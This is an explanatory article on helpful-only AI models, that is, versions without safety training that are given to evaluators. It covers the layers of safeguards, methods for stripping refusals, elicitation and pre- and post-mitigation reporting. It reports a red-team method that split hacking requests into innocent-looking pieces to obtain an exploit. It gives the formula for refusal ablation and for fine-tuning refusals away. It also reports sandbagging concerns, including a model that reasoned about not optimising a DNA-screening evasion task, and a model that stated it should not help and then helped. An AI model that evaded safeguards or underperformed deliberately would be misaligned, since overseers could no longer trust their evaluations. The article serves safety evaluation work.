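# Giving outside evaluators AI models without safety training

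## What a helpful-only model is and how it is made

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI model that its developer has trained to follow instructions but has not trained to refuse harmful ones. Companies that build large language models, the systems that generate text in products such as ChatGPT and Claude, make these versions mainly for testing and don't sell them to the public. A developer who wants to know whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon learns very little if the model refuses to discuss the subject, so the developer tests a version that will answer.

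Some developers also let government institutes, specialist firms and panels of scientists run such tests. Outside testing lets others check a company's claims about its own product, but it also gives more people access to a model that does not refuse requests. People in the field disagree about how much added access is worth accepting for the sake of that check.

A developer builds a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but has not learned to respond to a question by answering it. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Part of it rewards useful answers, and another part, called safety training or harmlessness training, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave acceptably. Both stages adjust the model's weights,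 the numbers that make it up. Developers save copies of the model, called snapshots, along the way.

### One request and the layers that could stop it

Claude Fable 5.1 is the model that Anthropic, an American AI company, released for general use in September 2026. If a user asks it to write ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for the key, four separate layers could stop the user from getting the program.

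Safety training changes a model's weights, so a trained model will usually decline a harmful request even without other safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its sibling Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of this (a system card is the technical report that a developer publishes with a new model). Anthropic sent the model harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, with no standing instructions and with the production filters off. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them.

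The next safeguard is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's words. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, the system prompt includes safety instructions, and the same test produced harmless responses 99.53% of the time. Failures fell from about one request in nineteen to about one in two hundred. Many of the failures were mild, since Anthropic grades this test strictly. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. A programmer who reaches the model through the API, the interface for other software, starts with no system prompt and so lacks this protection.

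Classifiers are filters that run alongside the model and block dangerous exchanges. For hacking requests, Anthropic uses two stages. A probe, a small detector that monitors the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then assesses the escalated conversation, and its output and the probe's together determine whether to block it. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding pair of models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's apps notify the user of the switch, while the API by default rejects the request and returns a reason.

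The classifiers triggered this hand-over so consistently on cybersecurity tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic left Fable's cyber scores out of the card for that reason. An outsider who ran a hacking benchmark on the public product would have measured mostly Opus 4.8.

Account monitoring happens too late to block an answer, but it lets a developer look across many conversations, while the other layers mostly judge only the current exchange. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, broke hacking tasks into small requests that each looked defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 answered them. Anthropic reports that in four sessions the testers ended up with a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), though only with the help of a weaker second model that supplied the critical steps. A record of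 the whole account might reveal such an attack even though each request gives a filter little to catch.

### Five versions that reports confuse

Remove different layers and the ransomware request meets quite different models.

A base model has no safety training, but it hasn't been trained to follow instructions either. If asked to write ransomware, it may continue the text of the request, as if it were a forum post, and never write the program. A helpful-only model writes the program as well as it can. A classifier-off model has no outer filters but keeps its safety training, so it will most likely refuse to write the ransomware and help with more ambiguous work, such as building an exploit for a known flaw as part of a benchmark.

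A trusted-access version goes to approved customers for real work rather than testing. The current example, Mythos 5.1, has the same weights as Fable 5.1, but Anthropic relaxes some of the filters on biology, and soon on cybersecurity, for vetted people and organisations. A security researcher with that access gets help that Fable 5.1 would block. The safety training still applies to the ransomware request. The released model, Fable 5.1, has every layer in place.

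| Version | Follows instructions | Safety training | System prompt | Classifiers | Account monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Poorly | None | None | None | Depends on access terms |
| Helpful-only model | Yes | Left out or trained away | Tester's choice | Off | Depends on access terms |
| Classifier-off model | Yes | Kept | Tester's choice | Off | Depends on access terms |
| Trusted-access version | Yes | Kept | Varies by product | Some relaxed | Normally kept |
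| Released model | Yes | Kept | Present in the developer's own apps | On | Kept |

The last column varies for test versions because some evaluators work under zero data retention, meaning the developer keeps neither their prompts nor the model's outputs.

Developers' own language makes these versions easy to mix up. In the September card, Anthropic says the helpful-only version "does not include any safeguards", and in the next paragraph it describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" too. Yet Mythos 5.1 shares its weights with Fable 5.1 and, with all the outer filters off, still responded harmlessly to about 95% of harmful requests. "Safeguards" means everything, including safety training, in the first description but only the outer filters in the second. Anthropic also uses the name Mythos 5.1 for more than one configuration. It ran its hacking benchmarks on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards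 off, which is a classifier-off model, and one of its behavioural audits on Mythos 5.1 with every classifier except the cyber ones, which is close to what a trusted customer gets.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's wording. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that organisations working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested GPT-5 "both with and without safety mitigations", which could mean a helpful-only model or one with its classifiers turned off. Elsewhere, OpenAI uses the narrower term "helpful-only" for the model that a panel of subject experts used to try out their own biological scenarios. When a report mentions a model "without safeguards", it is useful to find out whether the model itself would still refuse if nothing else blocked the request.

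OpenAI defines its term in a footnote to the same piece: "Helpful-only models answer any request, even if the request is harmful." It adds that post-training methods produce this behaviour. Anthropic instead defines the model by its lack of safety training. The two definitions usually cover the same models, but a model without safety training may still refuse the occasional request, as Anthropic has found with its own helpful-only versions. Taken literally, OpenAI's definition would exclude those versions, so it is better to read it as the goal and Anthropic's as a description of the attempt.

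In July 2026, Anthropic tested how far Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version tried but fell well short of running one by itself, which showed the limits of its skill. The fully trained model refused, so its score would have been reassuring but would not have measured skill.

### Where the idea came from

The helpful-only model began as a by-product of a training method. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to make an assistant that was both useful and safe, and they treated these as separate qualities with separate data. They hired crowdworkers to chat with a language model that offered two replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for advice or for help with a piece of writing and picked the better reply. Workers on the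 harmlessness task red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to provoke it into something bad, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply. The first round produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

Bai and colleagues then trained a preference model, a second model that reads a reply and gives it a score, *r*. The scores predict which of two replies a person would choose:

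P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two replies with equal scores have even odds, and a lead of one point gives about a 73% chance of winning. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the assistant writes replies, the preference model scores them, and training nudges the assistant's weights towards whatever scores well. The full reward was the score minus a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

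total reward = r − 0.001 × D

where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the assistant's distribution of replies has moved.

How the assistant responds to a dangerous request depends on the comparisons used to train the preference model. If these include the harmlessness data, a polite refusal to help with the bank robbery scores well. With the helpfulness data alone, the reward doesn't penalize dangerous answers, and a refusal scores badly because it is unhelpful. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance when tested on the other, so a model trained mainly on helpfulness tended to prefer the harmful reply. Assistants trained for helpfulness alone were "far easier to red-team" than those trained for both.

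Training for harmlessness could also make models less helpful. Some early assistants told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues plausibly suggested that harmlessness was easier to learn, since a reply like "I can't answer that" is enough to score well on nearly every hostile prompt, while being useful takes more sophistication. The data made the problem worse because the red-teaming workers always picked the more harmful reply, so the model learned what to avoid but not how to answer a bad request thoughtfully. The team partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training, and found that larger preference models were better at handling both kinds of data at once.

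A base model has no refusals to remove, but a tester who used one in place of a helpful-only version would tend to underrate what the finished system can do. When Bai and colleagues compared their trained assistants with the base models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the larger assistants did better on almost all of them. The team also let crowdworkers judge harm by their own intuitions, and those workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Safety training of this kind therefore does not give a model a single clear rule that someone could later remove intact.

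In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up from the same group, the researchers first trained models on the helpfulness data alone and then used them as the starting point for harmless ones. For comparison, they also trained models on both kinds of data. At that stage a helpful-only model was an intermediate step toward a finished assistant. Only later were such models used in place of the finished assistant in tests of dangerous skills, as they are now.

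### Two ways to make one

A developer can get to a helpful-only model from either side of safety training.

One way to make a helpful-only model is to leave out the refusal training. The developer splits off a branch of post-training, trains it to follow instructions and in skills such as coding, and withholds the examples and rewards that teach refusal. The 2022 models were made this way. The other way is to take a model that already refuses and train it further until it mostly stops.

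Developers do not always say publicly which method they used. OpenAI mentions only post-training methods. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic writes that outside evaluators test versions "without harmlessness training", which sounds like a separate branch. In a later chapter, it refers to variants with "behavioral harmlessness safeguards trained away", which sounds like the second method. Anthropic may use both methods, or may not intend a distinction.

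The choice affects testing. A branch is attractive because it has never been rewarded for refusing, but from the split onwards it is in effect a different model. Modern post-training is long and produces much of a model's skill at coding or multi-step work, so the developer has to repeat all of it on the branch or accept a variant that lags behind the product. Training refusals away avoids this problem because the variant shares nearly its whole history with the released model. However, the extra training may suppress the act of refusing while leaving the dispositions behind it in place, and any further training can also weaken skills it was not aimed at.

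Something like the first of those effects appears in the June card. Anthropic observed that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 would say that an AI should not help with some misuse and then help anyway. This is roughly what one would expect if training had changed the model's behavior but not its learned opinions. It does not prove that Anthropic used the second method, because the company's training data includes text generated by other models, and a branch that never had safety training could pick up the language of refusal from that text.

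Adversarial fine-tuning is a related technique that tries to find out how dangerous somebody could make a model. It takes far more computing power and expertise than making a helpful-only model, which shows what a system will do once it stops refusing. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it worried less about refusals than about the capabilities a malicious owner could add. It therefore trained the model further to estimate the worst such an owner could achieve in areas like biology and hacking. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its method and did not expect them to repeat the work.

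### How well it stands in for the released model

Evaluators use a helpful-only model to draw conclusions about a different model, the one that the developer releases or that a thief might steal. The two models don't match perfectly, and Anthropic's two 2026 cards for its largest models describe the differences fairly openly.

The simplest problem is timing, because human testing takes weeks and has to start before training ends. The experts who probed Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical weapons generally worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which Anthropic calls "representative". The card's summary of its risk findings states that all the evaluations in that section used the final snapshot, but the detailed account a few pages later corrects this. Red-teaming, trials with human participants and the automated tests on known biological weapons were all prone to refusals, and several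 of the scores come from the earlier version.

Helpful-only models can retain some tendency to refuse. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had another of its models grade 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only version, for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. Researchers read the nine that scored above a threshold. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing in its written reasoning before deciding to make a proper effort. In two others, the task was to design DNA fragments that would evade gene-synthesis companies' screening of orders, and the reasoning expressed an intention not to optimise too hard for evasion.

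Eight transcripts out of 1,700 is under half a percent. That figure is a minimum, since it depends on the threshold and on the grading model detecting the behaviour, but it fits Anthropic's view that the tendency hardly affected its conclusions. Anthropic also argues that the model rarely acted on its stated doubts and readily pointed out weaknesses in its own work, so an expert using it would probably have noticed any holding back and pushed past it. This last argument applies well to the human exercises but less well to automated tests, such as the DNA screening task, where nobody is there to push.

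Skill is the hardest part to determine. Experts who worked with the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 reported overconfident first plans, order-of-magnitude scaling errors and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic saw some of the same faults in the ordinary model but says they "may be more pronounced" in the helpful-only one. If so, the experts were judging a somewhat worse assistant than the one Anthropic later deployed.

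To settle how much this matters, a developer could give both versions the same tasks, choosing ones that neither refuses, and report the difference in performance. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that it had not compared the performance of Mythos 5's helpful-only version with that of the final model, and that it expected their risk-relevant abilities to be broadly similar. That expectation is reasonable but untested, and the human trials on biological weapons, which are among the most important evidence in the card, depend on it.

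Anthropic did publish a comparison of behaviour, running a reduced version of its automated audit on Mythos 5 and its helpful-only variant, with about 1,450 investigations of each. Another helpful-only model, a variant of Opus 4.8, conducted the investigations and scored the results. Anthropic found few significant differences in safety-related behaviour. Like Mythos 5, the variant very rarely took harmful actions on its own initiative. The largest differences were in signs of apparent wellbeing and in the mismatch, described earlier, between the variant's stated views and its actions. Anthropic left out the scores for cooperation with human misuse, reasoning that a helpful-only model is bound to do worse on them.

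This is useful evidence about whether removing safety training might leave a model with strange goals that would corrupt the tests. It is much weaker evidence about the model's skill, because the investigator could take at most 50 actions per case, the models had no working computer environment, and the audit did not measure whether the variant knew as much virology as the original.

An older snapshot, leftover reluctance and less reliable judgement would each make a helpful-only model look less dangerous than the finished system without its safeguards. Because most of the known defects have this effect, it makes sense to read the model's scores as a lower bound on how dangerous that system would be. The scores would overstate the danger if safety training had destroyed knowledge that the helpful-only version kept. Bai and colleagues found little sign of such a loss in their larger models,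 although they worked with much smaller systems than today's and compared them with base models rather than helpful-only ones.

Developers can sometimes avoid using a helpful-only model by choosing tasks that the finished model does not refuse. Anthropic did this for its automated tests on novel biological weapons. One test required the finished Mythos 5 to model and design RNA sequences, and compared its results with those of 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. The work is harmless, so safety training does not interfere and the score reflects the finished model's own ability. The evidence is less direct, though, because testers must infer skill at designing a weapon from skill at designing RNA.

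## What evaluators can measure when the model does not refuse

A capability test gives a model a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. A refusal counts as a failure, even if the model could have done the task. When the model does not refuse, an evaluator can measure skill alone. Comparing this score with that of the safety-trained model shows how much of the latter's apparent safety comes from its safeguards.

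### How refusals distort a score

Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of the tasks in a test and succeeds on a share *p* of those it attempts. Its score will be

observed score = (1 − r) × p

The evaluator wants to know *p*, which is the score of a model that never refuses. If a model always refuses, it scores zero however skilled it is, just like a model that tries every task and fails.

In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, 60 are harmless and 40 are dangerous. The model refuses 10% of the harmless tasks and solves 70% of the rest. It refuses 90% of the dangerous tasks and solves 40% of the rest.

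| Invented example | Tasks | Refused | Attempted | Solved, on average | Solved if it refused nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 60 | 6 | 54 | 37.8 | 42 |
| Dangerous | 40 | 36 | 4 | 1.6 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 42 | 58 | 39.4 | 58 |

The model's raw score is 39.4%, but it would score 58% if it refused no tasks. Dropping the refused tasks and scoring only the 58 attempts gives 67.9%, which is too high because the model does better on harmless tasks, and these make up 60% of the test but 93% of the attempts.

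Scoring the two groups separately corrects for the mix of tasks, but the estimate for the dangerous tasks, which the evaluator needs most, is then based on only four attempts. A model that can solve 40% of such tasks would fail all four about 13% of the time. If a model solved two of the four, a standard 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from roughly 7% to 93%.

The example also understates the problem, because it assumes that the four attempted tasks are typical of the forty. A model is more likely to attempt the dangerous tasks that look mildest, and running the test again would produce more attempts at the same tasks. A model may also refuse in part, for instance by answering a question about a pathogen in general terms but leaving out the protocol. A grader may count that as a failed attempt, in which case reluctance lowers *p* as well.

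Without further assumptions, an evaluator can only put limits on the true score. The model might have succeeded or failed at each task it refused, so the true score lies between the observed score and the observed score plus *r*. For the dangerous tasks in the example, that range is 4% to 94%.

Refusals can also reverse the ranking of two models. A model that refuses half its tasks and solves 80% of the rest scores 40%, below a model that refuses nothing and solves 45%.

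Refusal rates are also a poor measure of danger. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes an audit of 32 models for their ability to generate harmful biological sequences. The audit used the rate of valid outputs as a proxy for skill, and this rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often a model produced something functionally harmful. It also distinguished between models that refusal rates could not. Among some of the models, those that refused more often also produced harmful sequences more often, probably because the more skilled ones triggered more partial refusals but still gave plausible answers when they complied. A developer could therefore release a more dangerous model that refuses as often as its predecessor.

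*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, explains the problem with each common measure. A test of knowledge alone overstates risk, because a model with hazardous knowledge may refuse to share it. Refusal rates can understate risk, because a model that refuses most requests may give usable instructions when it does comply. Scores for the harmfulness of answers cover only the requests that the model answered, and the 67.9% in the example has the same problem. *FUSE* reports these measures separately and does not combine them into one number.

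### Why a decision needs both results

Evaluators call a test run before safeguards are added "pre-mitigation" and a test with them in place "post-mitigation". In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argued that developers should publish the results of both. They define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing and is at least as capable as the finished version on uncontroversial tasks. They recognise that a developer may train skill and refusal together and so never have such a model. The developer then has to make a helpful-only version specially.

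A reassuring test result from a model with safety mitigations can mean either that the model lacks the skill to do harm or that it has the skill and refuses to use it. The difference matters when safeguards fail. An attacker might find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals), retrain the model through a fine-tuning service, or steal the weights, but none of this helps much if the model doesn't know how to make a weapon.

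Bowen and colleagues work through the possible combinations:

- **Low skill, reliable refusals.** The developer can probably release the model widely, even its weights.
- **Low skill, weak refusals.** Release may still be safe, but the developer has learned that its safeguards aren't ready for a more capable successor.
- **High skill, reliable refusals.** An API may be a safe way to offer the model, provided the developer guards the weights and is very careful about letting customers retrain it.
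- **High skill, weak refusals.** The developer should strengthen the safeguards before any release.

One objection is that a developer only needs a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. On this view, the developer could stop testing once it showed either that its model lacks a dangerous skill or that the model reliably refuses harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should inform future plans as well as the current release.

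That reply is more persuasive for skilled models than for weak ones. A developer that relies on refusals needs to know what would happen if they failed, because that determines how much it should spend on protecting the weights. If a model cannot do the harm in question, testing its refusals is useful mainly as practice for the next model, and the current decision doesn't depend on the result.

Safety arguments for the leading models of 2026 require evidence about both safeguards and capabilities. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, so the company's safety argument for known weapons depends on classifiers, access controls and security.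 For novel weapons, Anthropic still argues that the model isn't capable enough, based on tests of what it can do without refusals. Anthropic called this conclusion much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

#### A demonstration on four models

Bowen and colleagues illustrated their argument with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no helpful-only versions of these models, so they estimated skill with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. These questions test knowledge that could be useful for making weapons, but they are harmless enough that ordinary models almost never refuse them.

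To measure refusals, the team had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that sounded more like a real attempt to make a chemical weapon. They kept the 39 requests that another model, Llama Guard, classified as unsafe. An automated grader then checked whether each model complied.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while the other three models complied with 10–15%. So GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge but very different safeguards, and a knowledge test alone would not have shown that difference.

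*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the work, turns these figures into verdicts using limits of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance. By those limits, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards, o1 was suitable for an API with well-protected weights, and the other two might have been safe even as open models. The researchers stress that the limits are arbitrary. If 80% accuracy were acceptable, all four models would count as low in skill. The compliance figures are also rough, since 10–15% of 39 requests is four to six answers. The exercise shows how to combine the two measurements but gives little reason to trust any of the verdicts.

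#### What companies published

The same paper's survey found that few companies reported both results. OpenAI came closest, with a detailed comparison of o1's performance before and after safeguards, using tasks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but did not explain how often those versions still refused. It also published no matching results for the finished models.

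For Gemini 1.5, Google reported only on the finished model and mentioned more frequent refusals without giving a rate. Its cloud platform let customers fine-tune the model on any data, which made the safeguards trivial to remove. Meta published one sentence on its weapons testing for Llama 3.1, reporting no meaningful uplift without specifying which version it had tested. In a separate cybersecurity study, Meta described some tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused requests. Alibaba published a brief test of refusals for its Qwen models, and DeepSeek's model card for V3 had no safety evaluation.

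Outside evaluators mostly tested finished models too. Bowen and colleagues cite METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and suggest that evaluators may have lacked access to anything else.

The March 2025 survey covers models that are now old. OpenAI and Anthropic have since given outside evaluators model versions with fewer safeguards, though the complaint about vague wording is still partly valid.

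### Removing refusals from Llama 3

Researchers can study the effect of refusals without a developer's help by using open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) does this for Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. It defines the safety gap as the difference in a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" with and without its safeguards.

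A direct measurement would put realistic, dangerous questions to both versions and have experts check the answers. The team knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. It therefore measured knowledge and willingness separately and multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

This is the same formula as for the observed score, since compliance is 1 − *r*, but accuracy and compliance come from different questions. Accuracy comes from WMDP, which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions. The software checks which of the letters A to D has the highest probability of being the model's first word, so it gets an answer even if the model would have written a refusal. Compliance comes from open-ended requests that a language model generated and Llama Guard screened. There are 283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and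 516 on cyberattacks.

The team removed safeguards in two ways. The first was fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The second, refusal ablation, involves no training. It compares the model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts and takes the difference as a "refusal direction", *d*. It then changes every weight matrix *W* so that the model can no longer write anything along that direction:

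W′ = W − (d dᵀ / ‖d‖²) W

Refusal ablation reduced the quality of answers to harmless questions less than fine-tuning did. This matters to evaluators because a model that has lost skill when its refusals were removed will make the original look less dangerous than it is.

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports biology tests of Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the individual weights, whose number is a rough measure of a model's size). Larger models answered more of the WMDP questions correctly, and compliance rose steeply once the safeguards were removed. The paper concludes that the safety gap widened with model size.

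Bowen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in chemistry and published figures for each model. They fine-tuned five Llama 3 models on 55 harmful requests with detailed answers, then tested refusals on the 39 dangerous chemistry requests. The last two columns below show their accuracy figures multiplied by the share of requests the model did not refuse.

| Llama model | Accuracy, before → after | Refusals, before → after | Accuracy × compliance, before → after | Gap in points |
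|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 1 billion | 22% → 23% | 74% → 8% | 6% → 21% | 15 |
| 3.2, 3 billion | 28% → 29% | 84% → 3% | 4% → 28% | 24 |
| 3.1, 8 billion | 54% → 52% | 80% → 8% | 11% → 48% | 37 |
| 3.1, 70 billion | 64% → 64% | 46% → 8% | 35% → 59% | 24 |
| 3.3, 70 billion | 66% → 66% | 64% → 21% | 24% → 52% | 28 |

Fine-tuning removed most refusals and barely changed the models' measured knowledge. The gap between scores before and after fine-tuning was widest for the 8-billion-parameter model and narrower for the larger ones, because those refused less before fine-tuning. A small gap can therefore mean that a model knows little or that its safeguards were already poor, so anyone using this measure needs to see both scores as well as the difference.

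Multiplication also makes the smallest model look more dangerous than it is. The 1-billion-parameter model scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. After fine-tuning, it answers questions without refusing but has almost no knowledge of the subject, and its "effective" capability is still 21%. The 3-billion-parameter model was barely better than chance.

A bigger problem for the method is that the models' open-ended answers did not clearly improve after fine-tuning. Accuracy on the dangerous requests fell in the three smaller models, stayed at 15% in Llama 3.1 70B and rose from 15% to 23% in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers have little confidence in these scores because the automated grader makes mistakes. For example, the original 3-billion-parameter model scored 18% while supposedly refusing 84% of requests, although it could then have answered at most 16%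 correctly. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about inferring from a model's multiple-choice scores that it can give dangerous help.

These 2025 results come from models far weaker than today's strongest systems. They are good evidence that about fifty examples were enough to remove most refusals from an open model of that generation. They don't measure the gap in a current closed model, or how well fine-tuning on a small dataset approximates a helpful-only version made by the developer.

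### What experts learn from using one

To find out whether a model would help someone through months of laboratory work, developers ask specialists to use it on realistic problems, because multiple-choice questions can't show this. This testing is difficult if the model keeps ending the conversation.

OpenAI's panel of subject experts tried their own biological scenarios, from beginning to end, on helpful-only versions of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. They scored how much the guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. They did this to test OpenAI's claims about "novice uplift", or how far the model could bring a motivated beginner towards competent work. According to OpenAI, the experts' feedback distinguished places where the model materially helped with a particular step from places where it offered less useful summaries.

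OpenAI used the exercise in its assessment of both models before release. Its overview of outside testing gives no scores and leaves the panel's findings to the two system cards, so readers can't tell from the overview alone how often the help was material. A weakness of the design is that experts were estimating what a novice could do with the answers. A specialist may overlook gaps that would stop a beginner, or dismiss as obvious a hint that a beginner badly needs.

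Anthropic publishes more detail about its own panels, which used helpful-only versions of its Mythos models. For Mythos 5.1, experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biology experts' median rating was 2, which means the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. In chemistry, two experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4. The spread suggests that ratings depend heavily on the tester and the scenario, and the panel is too small to average out those differences.

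A trial with a comparison group gives better evidence of uplift. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to seven chemists with doctorates and had three others work on the same problem, designing a novel chemical agent, with only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because that group had only three people. The participants' attack plans looked plausible on paper, but the model couldn't resolve their unvalidated physics or problems of scale.

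In a separate biological trial, five teams each had a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in acquisition and production. Experts found critical gaps in all five plans.

The experts learned that Mythos 5 was strong on literature and logistics and weak at recovering from its own errors. They could not have learned this from a model that refused, because its refusals would have shown only which requests it declined. The finding helps a developer decide which requests its classifiers most need to block.

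### The same test on both versions

Published comparisons of a helpful-only model and the finished version on the same test are still uncommon. Anthropic usually runs each test on the version that suits that test, using helpful-only models for most tests involving known weapons and finished models for tests of refusals. But its 2026 system cards compare the two versions on a simulated influence campaign.

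The test puts a model in charge of a multi-week operation on several simulated social media platforms. The model can create accounts, publish posts and track their performance, while the simulation imposes bans and rate limits. In one scenario, the model has to depress turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the other, it has to find demographic divisions and inflame them. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reports the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level.

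| Model | Helpful-only, voter suppression | Helpful-only, polarisation | Fully trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 | Refused |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 | Refused |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 | Refused |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 | Refused |

The fully trained models' results are identical, but the helpful-only scores differ by as much as 11 points on the same scenario. Anthropic had found the helpful-only Opus 5 well short of running a campaign alone. Less than two months later, Mythos 5.1 came close to the top of the scale, a change that someone who saw only the refusals would have missed.

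Mythos 5.1's score falls in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for manipulation. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It can also build relationships and change people's beliefs over time without their noticing. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the model scored near the top of what the test could measure and because other copies of Claude played the targets.

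Both reasons are sound, but neither is reassuring. A test can't show that a model is below the threshold when the model scores close to the maximum, and the doubt about simulated targets would apply equally to a low score. Until Anthropic has a harder test, it seems sensible to plan as if the model might have crossed the threshold.

Both scenarios obviously violate Anthropic's rules, so the refusals show only that the trained models refuse an undisguised campaign. A real operator could present the work as ordinary marketing or divide it into innocent-looking requests. To measure how much of a disguised campaign the models would carry out, an evaluator would have to attack the finished models' safeguards.

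### What removing refusals leaves unsolved

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and it takes more than compliance. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in 2024, lists five methods: improving the prompts, adjusting settings such as the randomness of the output, training the model further on the subject, getting round its safeguards, and building software around it that supplies tools and handles errors. A helpful-only version largely removes the need to get round safeguards, which saves time, but evaluators still have to do the other four. AISI said at the time that it was far from being able to claim it had got as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could.

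In a small example from Anthropic's results, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of the company's long virology tasks, slightly below an older model's 0.82. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped steps the grading scheme gave marks for, rather than to reduced ability. A better prompt might have recovered those points. Anthropic also expects that better prompting and software could reduce some of the faults its experts found, including invented citations and forgotten constraints in long sessions.

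Results also depend on the user's skill. In the Mythos 5 chemistry exercises, people with more expertise got more out of the model. With a hurried tester, a helpful-only version can score low for reasons unrelated to the model's limits.

Poor elicitation usually makes a model look weaker than it is, but it can also make a model look stronger. If an evaluator tunes the prompts on the same tasks it later uses for scoring, the score will be too high. AISI avoids this by using separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

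Training a model to comply removes open refusals, but the model could still sandbag, which means accepting a task and deliberately doing it badly. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated the transcript check it had run on Mythos 5, using 500 transcripts from the helpful-only version's tests on known biological weapons and 300 from the ordinary version's hacking tests. No transcript scored above 1 out of 10 for considering or carrying out sandbagging.

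That is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic calls the audit lightweight, and it relies on signs that appear in the transcript. Anthropic also says in the same card that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes a clean transcript weaker evidence. Evaluators who worry about sandbagging therefore want other kinds of access, and OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to its models' reasoning partly for this purpose.

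A helpful-only model is also the wrong model for testing how the released product behaves. Its refusal rate is low by design, so it can't show whether the product refuses a bomb-maker or wrongly refuses a nurse. Anthropic measures both kinds of refusal with the safety training in place. In one test of its coding tool, without the extra production filters, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests and assisted with 98.4% of legitimate or ambiguous ones.

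Some behaviour appears only when the classifiers are on. When a classifier blocks Fable 5.1, an older model often takes over. Anthropic found that this made the product slightly worse on several measures of conduct because the older model was less well behaved. Anthropic also tests the public version for resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads, since most users will have that version. An evaluator given just a helpful-only model would miss problems caused by how the product's parts work together.

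### When turning off the classifiers is enough

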